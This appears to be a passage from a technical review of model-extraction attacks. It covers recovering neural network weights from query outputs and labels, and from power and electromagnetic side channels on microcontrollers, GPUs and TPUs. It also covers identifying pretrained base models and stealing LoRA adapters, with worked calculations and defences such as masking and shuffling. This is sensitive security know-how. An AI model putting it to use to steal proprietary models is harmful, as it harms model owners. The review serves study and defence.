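The attacker, who doesn't know these numbers, sets x₂ to 0 and slowly raises x₁. The output stays at 1 until x₁ = 2 and then rises by 6 for every unit. With x₂ = 2, the bend is at x₁ = 3. The line through these two critical points is

x₁ − ½x₂ − 2 = 0

which gives the hidden neuron's weights and offset divided by 2. The slope of 6 supplies the rest, and the attacker can write

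y = 6·ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − 2) + 1

This network gives the same answer as the original for every input, although its two layers may share the factor of 6 differently.

In the example, the output is flat on one side of the bend, so the attacker can see where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, so neither side need be flat. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias produces the same bend, and the attacker has to work out each neuron's sign separately. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the next.

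### From seeing scores to seeing only labels

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024, later updated) traces how this idea developed. Jagielski and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues (2020) extended it to deeper networks, but they found the signs by trying every combination. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, and a layer of 256 has too many to try. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with inputs that activate chosen neurons, and recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual way of assembling a neuron's weights from several critical points failed in deeper layers. Their corrected method recovered 95% of the weights in every layer of an eight-layer network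 for reading handwritten digits.

All these attacks need precise numerical outputs. With only labels, the attacker can search for inputs where the victim's label changes. Chen and colleagues (2025) used such points to extract small networks with two classes, but their method takes exponentially longer as networks grow. Carlini and colleagues (2025) noticed that the boundary between two classes is flat within each region and bends where a neuron switches. By following the boundary to find these bends, they recovered the hidden layers of a network almost 500 times larger. They did not recover its last layer, and they attacked each layer assuming perfect knowledge of the earlier ones. Canales and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a way to obtain a last layer that always gives the same labels, though its weights may differ.

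| Attack | What the attacker sees | Layer sizes, from input to output | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (2019) | Numerical output | 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 300,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Numerical output | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Numerical output | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Label | 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | 5.9 million |
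| Carlini and colleagues (2025) | Label | 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 935,370 | No total (last layer missing) |

All the networks in the table used 64-bit numbers. A device that answers 30 queries a second would answer even the 5.9 million queries in just over two days.

### Why these attacks fail on most real models

Limited precision is the most immediate obstacle. In the one-neuron example, the attacker has to find the bend at x₁ = 2. A 16-bit floating-point number can be 2 or about 2.002, but nothing in between, whereas 64-bit numbers near 2 are less than a million-billionth apart. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker can therefore locate the bend only roughly, which makes the calculated weights inaccurate too. An app that accepts only ordinary pictures, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would restrict the attacker even more. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not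 Ciphers*, say that these attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to the larger 16-bit networks they study.

Depth makes the errors worse, because the attacker uses the recovered layers to calculate the inputs to the next one. In deeper layers, about half the neurons are off for any given input, so each critical point reveals only some of the weights. Some neurons are also on, or off, for nearly every input, and the attacker may need an enormous number of queries to see one of them switch. Ito and colleagues (2025) showed that this number grows exponentially with depth, so unlimited access to a device is little help.

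Many networks also have the wrong structure for the attacks in the table, which work on networks where every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Image classifiers often include max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. A neuron that switches on has no visible effect if its value is not the largest. When Coqueret and colleagues added max pooling to a network with only four hidden neurons, the bends in the class boundary no longer matched the places where neurons switched. Networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, including many language models, have no abrupt bends to find.

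### Finding the bends with a probe

An attacker who can take physical measurements of the device can avoid several of these obstacles. The divide-and-conquer attack of Coqueret and colleagues treats each layer as a separate small network and uses a side channel to detect when its neurons switch on or off. They placed an electromagnetic probe near a microcontroller, a small chip used in appliances. The signal during the ReLU calculation depended on whether the neuron was on or off. A standard clustering algorithm divided the recordings into two groups by similarity, without needing examples from a device the attacker had already opened.

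The attacker can then take two inputs that put a neuron in different states, test the input halfway between them, and keep halving the gap to find a critical point. The timing of the signal identifies the neuron, and the probe detects the switch even if a later pooling layer hides it. With enough critical points, the attacker solves linear equations for the neuron's weights.

Finding the signs also becomes easier. By comparing signals, the attacker can sort a layer's neurons into two groups, on and off, without knowing which is which. That leaves two possibilities for the whole layer instead of two for every neuron, and the wrong choice makes the equations for the next layer inconsistent. The attacker can replace a neuron that is always off with zero, and work out one that is always on from the equations for the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU to observe, so Coqueret and colleagues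 trained a replacement on the victim's labels.

For the small network that Chen and colleagues had attacked, this took about 142,000 queries instead of 5.9 million and gave 99.5% fidelity. It also worked on a 32-bit network with 1.7 million weights (93.2% fidelity, 67 million queries) and on a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier for small devices, which has 5,234 weights and a pooling layer (88.4% fidelity, about 400,000 queries). Errors still grew with depth. In the MobileNet, the largest error in a weight rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. But most of the lost fidelity came from the extracted last layer. When the researchers replaced it with the victim's real last layer, fidelity rose to 99.56%.

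These extraction results assume every reading of a neuron is correct. In measurements on 12 neurons, readings from a single trace were correct 85.9% of the time. Finding one critical point takes about 40 readings, so at that rate only 0.2% of the points would be correct (0.859⁴⁰). Taking a majority vote over 13 traces would raise the accuracy of each reading to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96%, but it would multiply the number of runs by 13. At 30 runs a second, extracting the MobileNet would then take about two days and the largest network about 11 months. The attacker would also need to handle the 4% of points that are still wrong. Coqueret and colleagues propose a way to do this but have not tested it.

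They also trained an ordinary surrogate of the MobileNet on the same queries, and it reached only 21.1% fidelity. The queries were random noise instead of pictures, so this result is not a fair measure of surrogate training in general. A thief who only wants a working classifier and has suitable pictures will usually do better to train a surrogate, which needs no probe. The divide-and-conquer attack is more useful for preparing further attacks, because more than 97% of the inputs that the researchers designed to cause mistakes in their copy of the MobileNet also worked on the original.

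Limiting the output to a label doesn't stop this attack, because the useful information comes from the probe. Coqueret and colleagues suggest protecting the ReLU calculation by combining its values with random numbers or by processing the neurons in a different order each time, but they have not tested either defence.

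## Can power and electromagnetic measurements recover the weights?

Coqueret and colleagues used a probe only to see whether a neuron was on or off. Other researchers use similar recordings to work out the weights, usually through correlation power analysis. Cryptographers developed this method to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards. Despite its name, it also works with electromagnetic recordings.

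### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

To calculate a neuron's output, a processor multiplies many inputs by weights and adds up the products. It can't add them all at once, so it keeps a partial sum and updates it step by step:

z′ = z + w·x

The chip multiplies the next weight w by its input x and adds the result to the partial sum z, giving a new partial sum z′. It then writes z′ over z in a register, a small store inside the processor. Each bit that changes uses a little energy, so the power consumption at that moment depends partly on how many bits change.

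The attacker chooses the inputs and therefore knows x. Anyone who has already recovered the earlier weights can also calculate z, which leaves only w. The attacker tries every possible value of w, predicts how many bits would change in each run of the model, and compares the predictions with the traces by calculating a correlation:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where hᵢ is the predicted number of changed bits in run i, tᵢ is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. A value near 1 means that the predictions rise and fall with the signal, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

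Suppose the partial sum is 4 and the unknown weight is either 3 or 5. The attacker runs the model four times, changing only x:

| Input x | New sum if w = 3 | Bits changed | New sum if w = 5 | Bits changed | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 19 | 4 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 | 29 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 2 | 44 | 2 | 13.8 |

Going from 4 to 9 changes three bits (00100 to 01001 in binary). The correlation is 0.997 for w = 5 and −0.07 for w = 3. The attacker keeps 5, uses it to calculate the next partial sum, and continues weight by weight and layer by layer.

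Real traces are much noisier, and a real weight has far more than two candidate values. Partial sums keep the search manageable because they let the attacker guess one weight at a time. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, while nine such weights guessed together have 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations.

### Finding the right layer and the right moment

The attacker has to know the network's architecture before recovering its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed how to find the architecture on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator chip whose internal design Google keeps secret. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface for the spot with the strongest signal, and recorded a trace of an unknown network. They then ran candidate layers with different settings on the same device and kept the settings whose trace matched best.

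Working through one layer at a time makes the search feasible. If each of ten layers had 1,000 possible settings, the attacker would try 10,000 layers instead of 10³⁰ complete networks. On models including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, the method recovered settings such as layer type, size and activation function with 99.91% accuracy. It did not recover weights, and it assumes the attacker can load other models onto the device.

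An attacker can learn when the chip uses a particular weight by practising on a second device of the same kind. The attacker records one set of traces with the weight fixed and another with the weight changing at random, then looks for moments when the two sets differ statistically.

### What researchers have recovered

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in 2019 with CSI-NN, which measured electromagnetic emissions from two microcontrollers. They recovered weights and the number of layers and neurons from small networks. Kurian and colleagues note that CSI-NN did not recover the offsets (biases) and that weight recovery failed on the 32-bit microcontroller.

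GPUs are harder targets because they run many calculations at once, at high speed and with unpredictable timing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers used in products such as cameras and robots. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe between components beside the chip. This involves opening the device, but not reading its memory or tapping its wires.

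They attacked a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters (weights and biases). On the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit numbers, they report extracting 9,564 parameters from two layers. Collecting the traces took 10 days, aligning them took another day or two, and recovering each weight then took about six minutes of computation. At that rate, a single machine would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

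On the newer Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues extracted 316 parameters from one layer. The chip multiplies four inputs by four weights in a single instruction, so the attacker sees only the combined result and must consider 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible sets of weights. Setting three of the inputs to zero isolates one weight, which has only 256 possible values. This is easy in the first layer but harder in deeper layers, where the inputs are the previous layer's outputs.

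These experiments used random weights instead of trained ones. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the *BarraCUDA* analysis also used the true values of the earlier weights at each step, so a wrong guess could not cause errors in the next one.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers and do most of the computation in large models. These circuits multiply the same weight by up to 16 inputs at once. The researchers added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero.

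The *Kraken* paper gives two figures for the average number of traces per weight, 300,000 and 100,000. *BarraCUDA* reports an average of about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, not the millions that *Kraken* attributes to it, so the average improved by a factor of three at most, although the new attack faced busier circuits running at a higher speed. Combining several moments from each trace helped further, and one weight took only about 10,000 traces.

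The same researchers placed an antenna a metre from a desktop graphics card, with glass between them, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They tested one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Horvath and colleagues say this is not yet a practical attack.

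The trick of setting inputs to zero is also harder to use on language models. The attacker chooses the words, but the model turns each word or piece of a word into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a single 32-bit weight from a network on a microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights and used them to learn what signal to expect for each possible number of 1 bits in the product w·x. To avoid testing billions of candidates, they searched the range from −2 to 2 in coarse steps, refined the six best results, and compared exact 32-bit values only at the end. The hardest wrong answers to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4 or another power of two, because these differ from it only in a few exponent bits.

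The attack found the exact weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more. But the target was the first weight in the first layer, which can be recovered without knowing any earlier weights, and the network has only 67 weights. Fillo and colleagues also used the same physical board for learning and for the attack, whereas a thief would have to learn on one device and attack another. They leave that case to future work.

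| Study | Hardware | Recovered | Traces per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, 16-bit | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | 316 parameters in one layer | Up to 3 million |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | 288 weights in one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
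| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller, 32-bit | 1 weight | 171 for 99% success |

(The same traces can serve for many weights, so an attacker does not need a new set for each one.)

### Why a network is harder than a cipher

None of these attacks recovered a complete trained network. *BarraCUDA* predicted that attacking more layers should not require more traces, and that a rich company or a government could afford the computing. Three of its five researchers later joined Qaiss and colleagues, whose results contradict the prediction about traces.

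To find out whether better equipment would solve the problem, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect equipment. Each trace gave the number of changed bits without noise. The table shows how many such traces they needed to make a copy as accurate as the original and, for comparison, to recover the exact key of the AES cipher. The times assume 100 runs a second.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces | Recording time |
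|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Under 10 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 | 3 minutes |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 | More than 33 minutes |

A network's depth affects the difficulty of the attack more than its number of weights does. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but the attack on ResNet-18 still failed in the second-to-last layer after 200,000 traces. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The ResNet-18 attempt also used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which cost more than $5,000.

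One cause is rounding. The gaps between 16-bit floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow, and near 8 they are about 0.0078. Suppose the partial sum is 8, the input is 0.5, and the attacker must choose between a weight of 0.5 and the next representable value, about 0.5005. The exact sums are 8.25 and about 8.2502, but the processor rounds both to 8.25. The attacker can't distinguish the two candidates from that trace, even with perfect equipment.

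Partial sums tend to grow as the processor adds more products, so later weights are harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues found that the correct value and a neighbouring one gave the same result about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost always for weights near the end of a long sum. In a cipher, by contrast, a small change in the key quickly changes many bits.

The other cause is that data vary less in deeper layers. A classifier gradually discards details that don't affect the class, and ReLU turns many values into zero. If a weight's input is almost the same in every run, the attacker's predictions barely vary, leaving little to correlate with the traces.

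Randomly initialised networks exaggerate this problem. In one such network the values soon exceeded the largest 16-bit number, and in another they shrank towards zero. The error rate was 100% from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. The attack got much further into the trained network, especially when the inputs were ordinary photographs instead of random noise.

Qaiss and colleagues also got more information from each photograph. An image network applies the same weight at many positions in a picture, and for each weight they used the position where the inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, this gave them a working copy of VGG-11, while using the same position for every weight did not.

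### Why an approximate copy is cheaper

The 5,000 traces for the eight-layer network produced a copy that matched the victim's accuracy but not its exact weights. Even 150,000 noise-free traces left some weights wrong. Rounding hides small differences from the attacker, but it also stops many of them from affecting the model's answers. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding removed the error from more than 80% of the partial sums within a few additions. ReLU removes other errors because it turns all negative values into zero, including slightly wrong ones. Some weights always receive an input of zero, so the attacker can't recover them but doesn't need them either.

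Inputs designed on the approximate copy also fooled the victim about as often as inputs designed on an exact copy. This is stronger evidence that the copy resembles the victim than equal accuracy alone.

An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest. The correlations show where to stop, because the best guess's lead over the others shrinks sharply in the first layer where recovery fails. In all three networks, recovering more layers reduced the amount of labelled data the attacker needed for training.

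### What noise adds

Real measurements are much less favourable to the attacker. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated traces of the eight-layer network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4, about 200,000 traces were enough for a working copy. A standard deviation of 8 required about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were too few.

They then estimated the noise level in *BarraCUDA* at about 850 by adjusting their simulation until it gave similar results. With that much noise and 12.24 million traces, they recovered only 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% of the weights in the second.

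At 100 runs a second, recording ten million traces takes about 28 hours, and an attacker who owns the device can wait that long. Real recording may be slower. If *BarraCUDA* collected 20 million traces in its 10 days of recording, the rate was about 23 a second, and ten million would take five days.

Recording the whole network at that noise level would take much longer. Averaging n recordings of the same input divides the noise by √n, so reducing it from 850 to 4 takes about 45,000 recordings of each input, or nine billion for 200,000 inputs. At 100 runs a second, that would take almost three years for an eight-layer network, even if the recordings stay aligned.

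This calculation may be too pessimistic for the attacker. The noise estimate comes from *BarraCUDA*, and *Kraken* has since shown how to use more of the information in each trace. Qaiss and colleagues also tested only floating-point arithmetic, while many phone models use small whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding unless the total becomes too large, so one of the two causes would disappear, leaving only the falling variability in deep layers.

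### What changes if the device is tuning the model

All these attacks assume that the unknown weights stay the same while the attacker records measurements. A device that tunes its model breaks this assumption. None of these studies tested the effect, so what follows is based on reasoning alone.

Suppose a weight is 5 in half the traces and 3 in the other half. Each value fits only half the data, and if the two sets of predictions are unrelated, the correlation roughly halves. The number of traces an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so this attack would need about four times as many. If every run changed the weight substantially, averaging would reveal very little.

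A phone that tunes its model once a night gives the attacker much more time. At 100 runs a second, the attacker could record 8.64 million traces between updates, far more than *Kraken* needed for its 8-bit weights. An attacker who controls the software may also be able to stop the tuning by blocking the training program or withholding new examples. A design that relies on the weights changing would have to prevent this and also stop the attacker from restoring an old copy before each run.

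Tuning with LoRA protects even less, because the base weights do not change. In the first layer, an attacker could keep averaging traces of the base calculation while the adapter changed. Deeper layers would be harder to attack, since their inputs depend on the adapters before them. Small updates might not matter much to a thief who only wants an approximate copy. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues suggest extracting only the adapter, but they did not try it.

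### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret into random parts. To protect a weight of 5, the chip might use 41 and −36 in one run and −90 and 95 in the next. It multiplies the input x by each part separately, so neither product alone depends on the secret, but the two products still add up to 5x. This at least doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU is also hard to mask, because the chip has to decide whether the total is positive without combining the parts where a probe could detect the result.

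An attacker can sometimes defeat masking by combining measurements taken as the chip handles each part of a masked value. This takes more traces because each measurement contains noise.

Shuffling means doing the multiplications in a different random order on each run. If a neuron has nine multiplications, a given one happens at the expected moment in only a ninth of the runs. By the same inverse-square rule, the attacker would need about 81 times as many traces. An attack that took 100,000 traces, or 17 minutes, would take 8.1 million, or about 22 hours. The partial sum before each step would also be uncertain, which makes the attack harder. But shuffling suits a processor that does the multiplications one by one, not a GPU or TPU that does many at once.

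For 16-bit networks, *BarraCUDA* suggests a defence with lower overhead, which is to start each partial sum with the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations to about 4.3 billion. The extra work is small because the processor has to add the bias at some point anyway. A metal shield can block an antenna across the room, but someone who owns the device can remove the shield.

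### Protecting chips already on sale

Masking usually requires hardware changes, and the Edge TPU runs only a fixed set of operations, without "if" statements. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds the protection into training. It trains several versions of each layer and chooses one at random for each run. It also chooses versions at random during training, so that any combination works, and adds a term to the loss that penalises similarity between versions.

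To choose among versions X, Y and Z without an "if", the chip can multiply the one it wants by 1 and the others by 0:

0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z = Y

This doesn't work directly for convolutional layers, which apply small groups of weights across a picture, because the compiler requires their weights to be fixed in advance. For these layers, the chip runs every version in random order and discards the unwanted results. With three versions, these layers need about three times the storage and calculation.

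To test the protection, Kurian and colleagues compared traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

where μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of traces, for the fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 in either direction indicates a leak. Switching versions leaves the averages unchanged but increases the variances, which lowers the score. If the chip switches equally between two signals a and b, the added variance is (a − b)²/4, so the versions need to be far apart. The small changes made by ordinary tuning would add much less.

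With very different versions, the score fell below 4.5 for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. But the score also depends on the number of traces, and an attacker who holds the device can keep recording them. If the averages differ at all, quadrupling the number of traces doubles the score.

Kurian and colleagues point out that the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. But an attacker working on the first layer faces only three versions, and the combinations matter only in later layers. The random choice must also be outside the attacker's control, because software that always selected the same version would make the weights constant again.

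## How does knowing the pretrained model help the thief?

Most attackers who measure a chip treat every weight as unknown. But if the developer fine-tuned a public pretrained model, a thief who identifies that model starts the attack knowing most of the developer's model and has to find only what the tuning changed.

### Working out which base it is

If the thief can copy the model file, identifying the base is a matter of comparing files. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, wrote a program that compares TFLite files from Android apps with the models in TensorFlow Hub, a public library. The program lists each model's layers, with their names, shapes and number formats, and counts how many changes would turn one list into the other:

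similarity = (L − D) / L

where L is the total number of layers in the two models and D is the number of changes. If the similarity is at least 80%, the program compares the weights and measures the longest unbroken run of identical layers. The length of this run shows how much of the base the developer left alone.

On Google Play, Huang and Chen found 114 apps with TFLite models other than Google's standard ones for detecting faces, barcodes and text. In 53 of them (46%), the developer had tuned a public model. One developer trained only new final layers for a traffic-sign app, while another retrained the whole model for a skin-cancer app. The paper's headline figure of 71.7% is the share of the 53 apps that Huang and Chen could fool with altered pictures, not an identification rate. Anyone who can read the file already has the weights, so the public model is useful here mainly because it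 comes in a format that allows further training.

Even if an enclave hides the model file, an attacker may still be able to identify the pretrained model from the response times and answers. *Stealing the Invisible* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 27 public image classifiers, with every layer tuned on CIFAR-10. The researchers first used response times to shorten the list of candidates, and the right one stayed on the list for 98.5% of 135 test models. They then sent images altered to cause mistakes, because different networks often make different mistakes on the same altered image. They compared the answers with those of tuned copies of each candidate and identified the right classifier 88.8% of the time on average, with fewer than 20 queries.

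Shukla and colleagues worked over a network connection, whereas someone holding the device could send thousands of pictures and time the candidate models on the same hardware. But the method uses the probabilities of the five most likely classes, so it would need changing for a model that returns only a label. The 27 candidates all had different architectures, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could distinguish two pretrained models with the same architecture.

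*Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a more detailed record of timing. A GPU runs a network as a long series of small programs called kernels. The researchers plotted when each kernel started and how long it ran, then trained an image classifier to recognise the plots. With 1,787 plots from 240 models, mostly language models, the classifier identified the right base model for 90.78% of the test plots. This figure may be optimistic because the researchers split the plots rather than the models between training and testing, so the classifier may have trained on other plots of the same models.

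The method works because different publishers' software uses different kernels. One version of the language model BERT-large, from the model library Hugging Face, ran 687 kernels, while one of Nvidia's ran 4,754. Tuned versions keep the kernel pattern of their base model. If a publisher has released several similar base models, the attacker can tell them apart by querying the stolen model, for example with words that only one of the bases learned. But the pattern depends heavily on the software, and converting a model to a phone format replaces much of it. Al Rafi and colleagues tested a desktop GPU, so their success rate may not carry over to phones.

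These success rates date from 2022 to 2024, and most of the models were image classifiers or relatives of BERT. *Origin Tracer* (2025) describes tests on 31 newer, open-source language models that developers had tuned with LoRA, starting from Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Mistral. The method estimates the rank of each layer's change from a candidate base model. This rank should be small if the candidate is the right one.

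### Starting the copy from the base

A thief who trains a surrogate can start from the victim's pretrained model instead of an unrelated network. Raj, Varma and Arora (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested this with Vision Transformers (ViTs), large image networks pretrained on 14 million pictures. In their best-known result, the owner had taken a public network, ViT-L/16, and trained only a new final layer to sort CIFAR-10 pictures. The thief also trained only a final layer on the same public network, using the victim's labels for 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The copy matched the victim's answer on 94.28% of test pictures.

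This is unsurprising, since the two networks shared all but about 10,000 of their 303 million weights. When the victim was a ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, the same thief reached only 73.20%. Raj and colleagues conclude that models built on large pretrained networks are easier to steal.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. With only its last layer trained, the ResNet-18 victim classified 80.74% of pictures correctly, while the thief's copy classified 82.97% correctly. The copy often disagreed with the victim partly because it didn't repeat the victim's mistakes, which wouldn't bother a thief who wants a working classifier. When the owner trained every layer, four ResNet victims reached 96% to 98% accuracy, and the copies matched 91% to 94% of their answers. Copies of two fully tuned ViTs matched 91% and 94%, so the difference on CIFAR-10 almost vanished.

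The thief's agreement with the victim was also lower on harder tasks. For the ViT-L/16 victim, it fell to 60.52% when classifying 67 kinds of indoor scene and 62.94% for 256 kinds of object. On the indoor scenes, fully tuned ViTs were still somewhat easier to copy than ResNets, with 54% to 56% agreement against 41% to 49%.

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much it helps to have the right base model. Their victims were ViTs with rank-4 LoRA adapters. For each victim, they trained one copy from the same base and another from a different one, using 10,000 queries per copy. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the victim's, for the older Knockoff Nets attack and the paper's own attack.

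| Task | Knockoff Nets, same base | Knockoff Nets, different base | StolenLoRA, same base | StolenLoRA, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 80.54% | 7.69% | 83.13% | 56.92% |
| Objects | 90.71% | 43.76% | 94.53% | 68.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 92.59% | 48.87% | 96.60% | 76.09% |
| Food | 90.62% | 15.89% | 88.47% | 48.90% |
| Flowers | 77.28% | 14.35% | 88.65% | 61.99% |

StolenLoRA needs no real pictures. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and a public image generator turns them into pictures. The attack then queries the victim only about pictures that the copy labels with low confidence or labels differently from the description. It reached 96.60% when the copy was built on the same pretrained model as the victim, and at best 76.09% when it was built on a different one. The paper's abstract gives the impression that the 96.60% was reached with a different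 pretrained model.

Having the right base added 21 to 40 percentage points to StolenLoRA and 44 to 75 to Knockoff Nets. Part of this gap may come from the quality of the second base, since a weaker network would do worse even with ordinary training. Needing fewer queries also matters less on a device, which can answer 10,000 of them within minutes. The larger benefit is that the right base makes up for poor pictures, which more queries often can't do.

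All these copies imitate the victim. Despite the name, StolenLoRA trains a new adapter and doesn't recover the owner's.

### Small changes to known weights

Tuning usually changes each weight slightly, because developers train in small steps and stop early to avoid erasing what the model learned in pretraining. When Al Rafi and colleagues compared pretrained models with their tuned versions, almost half the weights had moved by less than 0.002 and most by less than 0.01. For comparison, about 90% of the weights in one of their examples lay between −0.25 and 0.25. When they compared a tuned model with a pretrained model of the same architecture that it did not come from, fewer than 3% of the weights were within 0.002 of each other.

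The weights are not always so close. The earlier paper *Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models* (Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon, 2022) reports that the weights of Nvidia's tuned BERT-large differed from those of its base by about 0.025 on average, over ten times as much as in the versions from Hugging Face and Meta. When the researchers tuned Nvidia's base with Nvidia's own script, the difference was again small. The thief's advantage therefore depends on how the developer tuned the model.

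*Decepticon* uses this closeness to reduce the number of bits an attacker must read from memory. Suppose tuning changes a weight from 0.018 to 0.01908. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the two values have the same sign, the same exponent and the same first three bits of the fraction. The next two bits stand for 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹¹, and both change from 0 to 1. An attacker who reads only those two bits and takes the rest from the base gets

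0.018 + 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.01946

This is within 0.0004 of the tuned weight, and the attacker has read 2 bits instead of 32.

The attacker would read the bits using Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses rows of memory until neighbouring cells change. The resulting errors reveal secret bits. Al Rafi and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knows the pretrained model could skip reading about 90% of the weights and 85% of the bits, though they used weights they already had, not a victim's memory. They report that a copy of BERT-large built with this method gave the same answer as the victim model to 94% of 10,570 test questions.

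The small differences between the tuned weights and the public base still matter. In another test, an attacker who had the base but not the tuned weights needed at least 40% of the owner's tuning data to come within five percentage points of the victim's accuracy. The early layers mattered least. Replacing the first two layers of a tuned BERT-base with the originals reduced accuracy only from 80.1% to 79.1%, but replacing six reduced it to 64.6%. An attacker can therefore recover the last layers first and stop when the copy is good enough. Because the tuned weights are close to the base, the attacker can also compare whatever is visible with the base, which helps against models that run partly outside an enclave and against scrambled weights.

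### What LoRA leaves to find

With LoRA, the base weights don't move at all. If the base is public, as in *VeilTune* (2026), which tunes private adapters on public language models, only the thin matrices A and B are unknown. For a base matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, the counts are

base matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

adapter: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

The adapter contains 0.78% as many numbers as the matrix it modifies. The thief doesn't even need the owner's own A and B, because only their product affects the answers. For any invertible matrix M with 16 rows and columns,

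(AM)(M⁻¹B) = AB

so many different pairs do exactly the same job.

A software attacker may find the adapter in its own file. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that developers can store and share LoRA weights separately from the base model. At 16 bits per number, the adapter in this example takes about 260 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the base matrix.

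Developers can also merge the adapter into the base and ship only the sum, W + AB. A thief who has copied the merged weights can still recover AB by subtracting the public base. Subtraction also works on models tuned without an adapter. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base from fully tuned models and approximated the difference with a product of two thin matrices. They needed no training data, and the resulting adapters performed almost as well as the full models on text, image and video tasks. They wanted to make models cheaper to run, but a thief could use the same calculation.

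### Fewer weights, but not easier ones

The adapter's weights are each as hard to measure as before, but there are few of them. The small number seems most useful to an attacker who has to recover weights one at a time by measurement, and it is why *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues) suggests extracting only the adapter.

When running the language model that Horvath and colleagues studied, the chip adds eight products together before it stores the result. The researchers estimate that even an attacker who could keep seven of the products constant would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) combinations for each weight. At a billion combinations a second, one machine would take about five hours for one weight and 73 years for 131,072 weights. The researchers consider the search feasible for an attacker with enough computers, but they say that keeping the other products constant might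 require disturbing the chip with a laser, because the attacker can't freely choose the numbers that represent each word.

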